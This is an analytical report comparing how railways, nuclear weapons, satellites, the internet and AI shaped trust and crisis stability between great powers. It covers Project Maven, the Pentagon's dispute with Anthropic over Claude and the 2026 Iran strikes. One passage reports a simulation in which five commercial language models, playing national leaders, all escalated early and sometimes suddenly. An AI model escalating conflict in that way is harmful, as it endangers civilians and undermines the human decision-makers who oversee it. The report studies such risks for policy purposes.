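Experiments help to explain the restraint. Lonergan and Lonergan cite one by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which Americans were less willing to support military force after a cyber attack than after a conventional attack with comparable effects. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports another, in which 52 per cent of 800 online respondents chose to de-escalate a crisis and 18 per cent chose an offensive action that would escalate it.

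These respondents were ordinary people imagining a crisis, so the results are only weak evidence about how leaders would behave. If the public sees hacking as mild, leaders may also find it easier to start, not just easier to ignore. In a US survey experiment by Sukin, the public preferred cyber attacks to every other type of strike tested.

*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, by Lonergan and Lonergan, uses a dataset that, according to a set of reading notes, covers August 2005 to May 2020. It also studies American exchanges with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in detail. It finds little escalation and gives four reasons. Secrecy lets governments avoid a public confrontation, serious attacks take a long time to prepare, and the damage is usually limited. An attack can also expose access that a spy would rather keep. If AI makes attacks much quicker to prepare, preparation time will restrain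 escalation less.

### Trust and transparency

The internet created working relationships between engineers, but it gave governments new reasons to distrust each other. In 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, China barred Windows 8 from new government computers. In 2020, Britain ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Both governments feared that a foreign company might help its own state to spy, willingly or not. Trade in network equipment therefore became a security dispute, even though the equipment came from private companies with strong commercial reasons to keep their customers' trust.

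Private companies have made state hacking more transparent. In February 2013 the American firm Mandiant published evidence tracing a large spying campaign to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Security companies have since exposed hackers working for many governments, including Western ones. An intelligence agency might have kept the same discoveries secret to protect its sources.

This transparency is late and incomplete. Volt Typhoon had been inside some networks for years before anyone exposed it. Nobody can be sure how many similar intrusions remain, whereas the superpowers could use satellites to count each other's missile silos. The evidence also usually identifies the intruder more clearly than the motive.

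### Hacking in a crisis

In calm periods, hacking probably makes war slightly less likely, because it gives leaders a way to act without using force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off airstrikes, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computers instead. The Washington Post described the episode as part of a longer pattern that included 20 cyber conflicts between the two countries from 2000 to 2016. Valeriano and Jensen describe a similar case, in which Turkey shot down a Russian aircraft and a wave of cyberattacks then hit Turkish banks and government websites. They note that these attacks were preferable to missiles.

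But it is hard to show that hacking prevented force in these cases. The Institute for Defense Analyses calls claims that hacking calms crises "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because the underlying studies did not test them. An expert writing for the Atlantic Council accepts that hacking is fairly safe in everyday competition, but sees no evidence that it is safe in a military crisis.

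Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of cyber operations on stability can reverse. When leaders expect peace, a cyber attack can replace a more violent response. When they expect war, they may want to use their access to the other side's networks before it is found and closed. They may also see an intrusion they would have ignored a year earlier as the first move in a war. July 1914 is a close parallel because leaders then also valued a short head start and were unsure what preparations their rivals had begun.

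China and the United States have not had an acute military crisis since both acquired large hacking forces, so *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines a hypothetical one. It focuses on the need to enter an enemy's networks long before an attack. Volt Typhoon has since made the problem more concrete. If American officials found these hackers in the systems that control a Pacific base's power supply during a confrontation over Taiwan, they would have to decide quickly whether an attack was about to begin.

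Nuclear command systems are the most dangerous target. Lonergan and Lonergan are generally sceptical about escalation but make an exception for these systems. A government that finds an intruder there may fear that it will lose control of its weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this fear in a wargame with 580 players, some of whom had a weakness in their own nuclear command system or a way into the enemy's.

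In the wargame, players who had a way into the enemy's nuclear command system became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. However, some players who knew their own system was vulnerable gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or automated part of the decision. A wargame cannot show what real leaders would do, but these results suggest that secret access could be dangerous even if the other side never discovers it. No agreement between the United States, Russia and China specifically bans hacking nuclear command systems.

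## What the historical cases show when compared

None of the six technologies stayed wholly in civilian or wholly in military hands. General staffs came to influence where railways were built, companies took over the network that the Pentagon had paid for, and a nuclear power industry grew out of a bomb project. The table separates chemicals from biotechnology and rockets from satellites because governments treated them differently. A question mark means the rating is doubtful.

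| Case | Who led, early and late | Military use easy to tell apart? | Spread of use | Trust | Transparency | Crisis stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways to 1914 | Companies, later with general staffs | No | Wide | Fell: Russia's new lines frightened Germany | Mixed: lines in plain view, mobilization noticed late | Worse (?): a lead of days looked valuable |
| Aviation | Armed forces to 1918, then mixed | No until the mid-1930s, then yes (?) | Wide | Mixed: rivals shared safety rules but feared each other's bombers | Mixed: open registers, hidden pilots | Worse (?): fear of sudden bombing, airliners shot down |
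| Nuclear technology | Armed forces, later with a civilian power industry | No | Niche | Low, despite working agreements | Rose with inspections, fell after 2020 | Poor to 1962, then better (?) |
| Chemicals | Companies, but armed forces for weapons (?) | No | Niche in armed forces, wide in industry | Mixed: inspections work, accusations continue | High at declared sites | Slightly better (?): one confrontation eased, over Syria |
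| Biotechnology | Companies and universities, but armed forces for weapons (?) | No | Niche in armed forces, wide in industry | Fell: the Soviet Union cheated | Low: no routine inspections | No clear test |
| Long-range rockets | Armed forces, later with companies | No to 1970, then yes | Niche | Low, but enough for limits | Rose: satellites could count silos | Better after 1970 (?) |
| Satellites | Armed forces and spy agencies beside a civilian programme, later companies | Yes to 1970 (?), then no | Niche, then wide | Mixed: crews cooperated, weapons talks failed | High: both sides could see missile bases | Better, then mixed (?) |
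| Internet | Pentagon, then companies | No | Wide | Fell between governments, rose between engineers | Low: intrusions found late | Calmer in peacetime, riskier in a crisis (?) |

### How firm the ratings are

The columns on telling uses apart and on spread mostly follow Vaynman and Volpe. The one change is that the table treats military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as easy to tell apart only from the mid-1930s, when specialized bombers became common. Vaynman and Volpe score them that way for the whole period since 1903, but Coe and Vaynman quote officials who disagreed. In 1921 the British Foreign Office wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended.

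Chemicals and modern biotechnology have identical scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in their dead zone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also finds civilian and military uses hard to separate in both fields, but it is a single qualitative assessment that cites Vaynman and Volpe, so it adds little independent support.

Trust is hard to rate because a treaty is poor evidence of it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes, including gaining an advantage over the other side. Vaynman argues that states that expect each other to cooperate may not bother with a formal agreement until they become less sure of each other. A new treaty can therefore be a sign that trust is falling.

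The crisis ratings are the least certain. Historians dispute whether fear of acting too late drove Germany in 1914, luck may explain much of the nuclear record, and no two great powers have tested their hacking forces in an acute crisis. Satellites have become harder to rate over time. According to *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, the superpowers understood the Outer Space Treaty as protecting satellites that gave early warning, carried crisis messages or checked treaties. Armed forces now also use satellites to find and hit targets, which gives an enemy a reason to attack the satellites early.

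### Civilian or military leadership

If civilian leadership calms rivals, one expected reason is that companies trade abroad and reveal more than armies do. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) suggests another, which is that commercially driven technology tends to spread quickly, so whoever gets it first keeps a smaller lead. Rivals find it harder to copy technology that comes only from military research.

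Chemicals fit this explanation best, since the companies helped to write the inspection rules. But biotechnology companies were just as civilian and opposed inspections.

Railways are the strongest counterexample to the idea that civilian-led technology makes great-power relations more stable. Companies built most of them openly, and the technology spread, consistent with Horowitz's argument. France was far behind Germany in 1870 but had more rail lines to the front by 1913. However, catching up reassures only the country that was behind. Russia's progress frightened Germany, which was ahead.

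The danger from railways also came late. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, date the railways' greatest strategic importance to 1850–1890, based on their benefits across the economy and armed forces. The July 1914 crisis came 24 years after that period ended. A technology can apparently become most dangerous in a crisis after it has stopped being new, so a few calm decades under civilian leadership are weak evidence that it will remain safe.

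The argument for military leadership is that armed forces control the dangerous uses, so governments can count those uses and bargain over them. Nuclear missiles fit this argument best, and no company had a civilian market to protect. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the superpowers' stockpiles fell from about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each.

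Biological weapons are the strongest case against this view. The Soviet government signed a ban on them and then broke it, even though the military controlled the dangerous uses.

Few historical cases directly test the effect of switching between military and civilian leadership of a technology. The civilian takeover of the American nuclear programme in 1947 was largely formal. The growth of commercial satellites was a more substantial change. It improved transparency, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) reports that America's adversaries responded by investing in ways to threaten the satellites.

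### What rivals could see and check

A third explanation is that whether civilians or the military lead a technology's development matters less than whether rivals can see and check its military uses. Changes within a single case test this better than comparisons between technologies, because fewer other factors vary.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972, even though their armed forces owned the missiles throughout. Two studies, both co-written by Jane Vaynman, explain the change differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit rockets that had become easier to tell apart.

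The Space Review supports the satellite explanation by quoting a 1972 speech that called photographic satellites the "primary means of verification" for the new limits. The two explanations are compatible because satellites still had to photograph the new silos.

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. They were fairly easy to tell apart when the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and much harder by the time the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. This supports the explanation, but less cleanly than it first appears:

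- Satellites became harder to tell apart and more widely used at the same time, so the case cannot show which change mattered more.
- The treaty banned orbiting bombs that neither side much wanted, whereas the later talks concerned weapons that both were developing.
- Presidents had different aims. *Mutually Assured Surveillance at Risk*, by the historian Aaron Bateman, finds that Carter sought limits as part of a wider arms control agenda and that Reagan rejected them.

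Intermediate-range missiles are a useful third comparison because the weapons hardly changed. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987, once both governments thought the inspections safe enough. Governments can therefore sometimes make inspections safer without waiting for the technology to change.

The recent history of the same weapons is the strongest evidence against this explanation. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights all broke down, and New START has expired, even though missiles, tanks and aircraft could still be seen and inspected. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

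How easily others can see and check a technology still accounts for more of the differences among the cases in the table than whether civilians or the military led it. It helps explain which agreements governments could make, but not whether they wanted them. Leadership matters indirectly, because it affects how easily inspectors can check a technology and how much a host might reveal to them.

### Other causes

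Parity is the strongest rival explanation for the missile limits. Boudreaux, as summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, similarly argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. But the hotline and the partial test ban came before parity, and the anti-satellite talks failed after it. Vaynman and Volpe expect parity's effect to depend on the technology. If China caught up with the United States by building long-range missiles, the two could check limits on them fairly easily, but parity in cyber or space weapons would not solve the problem of checking limits on those.

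Recent scares led to the hotline and to the link between air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, but neither limited any weapons.

A shared threat can also encourage countries to cooperate, but their cooperation may harm others. The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Before 1914, France and Russia discussed railway plans closely because they both feared Germany, and the resulting lines made Germany more afraid.

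Good relations are a less reliable cause of restraint than they seem. War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Goodwill can also fade quickly. Less than a year after American and Soviet crews shook hands in orbit in 1975, the Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons, according to *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, published by the Arms Control Association.

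Timing also matters, though acting early does not always help. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either had put any there. They also banned biological weapons early, but without inspections, and the biotechnology industry that grew up afterwards opposed adding them. The chemical weapons ban came two decades after the biological one and included inspections. An early agreement can prevent a weapon from spreading, but governments may find it hard to add what it left out.

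### The limits of historical analogy

Much of what researchers know about checking compliance with agreements comes from nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Only two major agreements in other fields have had such requirements since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. Governments have since abandoned the European treaty.

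*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from a wider set of cases, including biosecurity and export controls, and examines how states broke the rules. Studying agreements this way can show how they work and fail, but is less useful for explaining why governments so often reach no agreement at all.

Researchers disagree about how well the nuclear comparison fits AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable for cooperation on most of them.

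The 2025 review, which covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history, lists several reasons for caution about comparing AI to nuclear technology. States controlled nuclear technology early on, while companies dominate AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. No AI disaster has created the kind of shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Some researchers compare the chips that train AI models to uranium, but chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Uranium also has no equivalent of a trained model that its developer releases to the public.

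The review still defends the analogy, arguing that nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, supplies warnings about policies that may fail, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. This is convincing for concepts and proposals but less so for warnings, because a plan that failed for nuclear technology might work for AI if the two differ enough. The review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the researchers it covers had probably already decided the comparison was useful.

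The review also cites Toby Ord's point that the past offers no direct counterfactuals, and a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe about relying on a single case and a biased record. Bias in the record affects most of the Cold War evidence here. Coe and Vaynman note that internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than American ones, so historians often know why Washington refused an inspection but have to infer Moscow's reasons.

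### What six cases can establish

Six cases are enough to disprove a general rule. Railways show that civilian origins do not guarantee stability, and the New START inspections show that armed forces can open their bases to a rival. The cases also show how mechanisms such as the fear of being a few days late work.

The historical cases cannot show how much difference civilian or military leadership makes on average, because they are too few and not independent. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union supplies most of the evidence on nuclear weapons, rockets, early satellites and biological weapons, so a single political change could affect several cases at once. In 1987, for example, the Soviet Union accepted inspections for both intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons.

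One pattern in the table is relevant to general-purpose technologies. Great powers never agreed to inspect each other's military use of railways, aircraft before the mid-1930s, satellites since 1970 or the internet, all of which were widely used and had military uses that outsiders could not easily tell from civilian ones. This does not prove that such inspections are impossible, especially since nobody seriously tried to negotiate limits on railways before 1914.

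## How AI has spread so far in civilian and military hands

The US armed forces paid for some of the earliest work on AI. In the 1950s the Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, and the Pentagon agency behind ARPANET supported university AI laboratories from the 1960s. Companies took the lead much later. In 2017 Google researchers published the design used in today's language models. These models run on chips developed from those in video game machines.

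Funding for AI now comes mostly from private sources. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) notes that AI companies earn their revenue from civilian customers, whereas Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, got up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the armed forces and NASA. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered investors about $81 billion of its shares (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That is about 400 times the value of the contract it had signed with the Pentagon the year before.

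### Commercial models in the Pentagon

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects in the footage, but thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main supplier. Its Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, sensor readings and intelligence reports on one screen and suggests targets to officers.

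Maven is military-led by the four tests of leadership. Companies wrote its software, but the Pentagon pays for it, decides who may use it and keeps the details secret. The general-purpose models the Pentagon has bought more recently had civilian customers first. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military use 18 months earlier.

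Defence contractors have also formed partnerships with AI companies. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contractors already offer software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps of an attack. The paper also describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to sort the incoming information. One of the strategy's priorities is to connect nuclear command and communications to this network.

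### Who decides what Claude may do

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the armed forces' use of Claude and stopped contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

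The department used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for that designation. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

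Other technology companies had reason to worry about the ruling. CCIA, an industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors cannot be sure whether their own does.

The dispute bears on the test of control because the Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but could shut the company out and turn to others. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration argued in court, while defending a data centre belonging to Musk, that it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. One company's refusal therefore does little to reassure Beijing, which cannot check whether the Pentagon is respecting a supplier's limits and knows that the Pentagon can find a supplier with fewer limits.

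### Iran, 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. After a month the total had reached 13,000, an average of about 430 a day.

It is hard to say how much of this speed came from AI. American intelligence had been studying possible targets in Iran for years, so officers did not have to find every target that morning. No public account estimates how many targets the same forces would have hit without Maven.

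Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* notes that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had escalated sharply only a day before the war began. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) also reports that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the most controversial strike. If the supplier does not know, a foreign government has little chance of finding out.

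That strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab on the first day. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

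Most of what the public knows about the causes of the US strike on a school in Iran comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026), the Russian state broadcaster's summary, adds that an American analyst had noticed years before the war that the site, once a military facility, had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the database that the armed forces use to choose targets.

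Several things remain unestablished:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. It is not clear whether the software picked the school out through its own analysis or passed on an old entry from the database.
- David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. Nobody has published evidence of who that was or how long they had to check.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. No public evidence shows whether Claude handled any information about the school.

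In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN story that the Pentagon had held up a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not released the probe's findings by 26 November.

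The missing link between the tool and the database could also have misled officers working with paper maps, but at more than 1,000 targets a day, people have less time to notice an outdated entry. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information in 1988, whereas at Minab the correct information apparently never reached the commanders. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

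Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. The war's most worrying lesson for crisis stability is that leaders can make this mistake. In 1914 generals hurried because they overestimated what a lead of a few days would bring them. Even if fast, large-scale strikes don't win wars, a government that believes an AI-equipped rival can destroy 1,000 of its targets in a day has a reason to strike early.

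Iran has no nuclear weapons and could not respond in kind, so the war is poor evidence of how the United States and China would behave towards each other. Simulations are not much better evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes one in which five commercial language models played the leaders of imaginary countries, and all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now several generations old, and armed forces mainly use AI to advise officers, not to replace heads of government.

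### Military-civil fusion

China's leading AI developers are mostly private too. Alibaba and Tencent fund their models with revenue from online shopping, games and advertising, and a hedge fund financed DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American companies in early 2025. State investment funds and local governments also provide money and computing power. China differs from the United States more in what the government can ask of a company than in how companies are funded.

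Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and equipment between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 became head of a new commission to direct it. That year's national AI plan applied the policy to AI. American officials often cite the policy as a reason to treat any Chinese technology company as a possible arm of the military.

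The Chinese military's contracts are better evidence of military-civil fusion than the slogan itself. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. Large state-owned defence groups and their affiliated institutes were still the leading suppliers. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and about two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

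The fusion policy has brought in many newcomers without displacing the old arms industry. The data are incomplete because the army does not publish its most secret contracts and companies may not disclose indirect ties to the state. Still, they show that an outsider who watched only the traditional arms makers would miss most of the suppliers.

Openly released models let an army use AI without a supplier. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy and adapt the model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. A year later Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that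 used a DeepSeek model.

Open release makes a model's abilities easier for a rival to assess, because the rival can download the model and test it. But it also makes military use harder to detect, because an army that downloads the model leaves no purchase order or contract.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover companies that install restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or an app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that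 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Under the draft, companies would still control their models within China, but the government would decide which of the best ones could be exported.

### Washington takes a larger part

The American government has also moved closer to the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards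 for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" task force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A foreign government may see the choice of an intelligence official as significant, since a commerce or science official could have led the same work.

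According to a New York Times story summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency went further and asked the two companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects banks and armed forces. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department tried to influence what private companies study, not only what it buys from them.

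The companies have also become more secretive for their own reasons. OpenAI stopped publishing the size and training methods of its leading models in 2023, largely because of competition. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that by November 2026 both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many of their employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Chinese officials therefore could not learn how far the companies had got even by testing every American product on sale.

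### Where civilian and military AI look alike

AI goes through several stages between a chip order and a weapon, and some are easier for outsiders to interpret than others. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to four of these stages.

| Stage | Civilian example | Military counterpart | How easily an outsider can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (chips, data, algorithms) | Chips that run climate models | The same chips running war-planning simulations | Hardly at all, though chips are easier to track than data or algorithms |
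| Capabilities | A model that helps doctors diagnose patients | A model that sorts battlefield casualties | Less easily as models become more general |
| Uses | Software that plans a company's deliveries | Software that plans an army's supplies | Moderately for software, easily for weapons hardware |
| Deployment | An office assistant that runs in a data centre | A small model on board a drone | More easily where each sector uses specialized models |

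The activities a rival can observe most easily reveal the least about their purpose. Training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and other sensors could probably detect it. But adapting a finished model to a new task costs a small fraction of what training it does, so a government could later adapt a civilian model for military use without building anything a satellite would detect.

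Weapons hardware is easier to interpret because it can do only a few things. Hickey writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to put the Aegis missile-defence system in the Black Sea because it would have been little use against Russian missiles. This limit made it easier to believe the American claim that the system was aimed at Iran. The owner of a general-purpose model cannot offer this kind of reassurance, because they cannot easily show what the model is unable to do.

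Hickey also suggests a rough measure of how closely the two sectors are linked: the ratio *y/x*, where *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian AI and *y* is the resulting percentage improvement in military AI. A ratio close to 1 means that civilian progress quickly becomes military progress. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work. Judging by the reports from Iran, it has almost certainly risen since then for intelligence and targeting, though nobody has measured it.

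AI might also make it easier to tell what other countries are doing. Analysts have more satellite pictures and sensor data than they can study, and models can sort through them for signs of a military build-up. The same models also make it easier to produce convincing fakes, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

### AI in the dead zone

AI is widely used, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe place it in their dead zone for both reasons, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). To learn what a general-purpose model was for, an inspector would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the host used it. This could expose far more than a visit to a reactor does, including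 military plans and trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to blur the line between civilian and military versions of other technologies that are now easy to tell apart. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missile launchers to an automated cargo ship and leave few outward signs. During the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, armed forces quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. This prediction fits software better than missile launchers, which someone still has to build and install.

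The verdict on AI is inferred from other technologies, since no great powers have tried and failed to negotiate inspections of each other's AI. But the dispute over Claude supports it in one respect. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the armed forces could do with a product that the company also sold to offices, and an outsider could not have told from any physical feature of the model which side had won.

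Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI, just as silos made missiles easier to tell from space rockets. Governments could run military systems on separate networks and special hardware, or mark them with a digital watermark. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could enforce such rules together as an "AI cartel".

In 2025 they expected breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because companies would want to sell them, an assumption that already looks doubtful. They did warn that a visible commercial sector could be cover for military work, but if companies keep their strongest models for internal use, rivals won't see those commercial advances either.

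### What electricity did for armies

AI can make a country stronger in war even if its military never uses it. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, study this effect in the case of electricity, which, like AI, is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, spreads through most of the economy and makes other inventions more useful. They find that electricity strengthened armed forces through many small improvements, such as searchlights, radios and gun controls, rather than through the death rays that popular magazines of the time had predicted. It also helped factories make more weapons.

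These benefits of electricity came slowly, and armed forces depended on civilian electricians, suppliers and power stations for them. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills could earn $100. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts but had to adopt alternating current because commercial power companies used it.

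Unlike Britain, Russia lacked them. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The Russian armed forces tried hard to make up for this by training scientists and subsidizing companies, and they did well in a few specialities such as electric mines. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to its unencrypted messages and captured about 100,000 men.

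Russia was behind Britain in most industries, so electricity might not be the real explanation. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. Russia was much closer to Britain in this field. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and in the Baltic its newest class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines there. This makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation for the gap in electricity. The comparison still covers only two countries, and bad generalship also contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg.

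The finding qualifies Horowitz's argument that commercial technology spreads fast and shrinks the leader's advantage. An army can download a model in an afternoon, but it may need many years to retrain its officers and reorganize its staff to use it. Open release therefore does more to equalize armies' access to models than their ability to use them.

It also weakens the case that civilian leadership reassures rivals. If a broad civilian base makes armed forces strong in the long run, Chinese and American planners each have reason to worry about the other country's data centres, even those that serve only shops and hospitals. German leaders similarly feared Russia's railways because of what they would make possible a few years later.

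Ding and Dafoe think that writers who expect AI to transform armed forces within ten or twenty years are too hasty. The Iran war does not refute this view, because Maven took nine years to get from a trial with drone video to 1,000 targets in a day, and it changed one part of military work. Maven's role in the war fits their expectation that AI will matter more for intelligence and decisions than for new kinds of weapon.

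### How far AI is still civilian-led

The four tests now give different answers, as they did for railways before 1914.

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Private investors and customers | Mostly companies, with state help |
| Who controls it? | Companies, but the Pentagon increasingly sets the terms of military use | Companies, within limits the government sets |
| Who used it first? | Civilians for general-purpose models, the armed forces for Maven | Civilians for general-purpose models |
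| How secret is it? | Products are public; military uses and the strongest models are not | Many models are open; military uses are mostly hidden |

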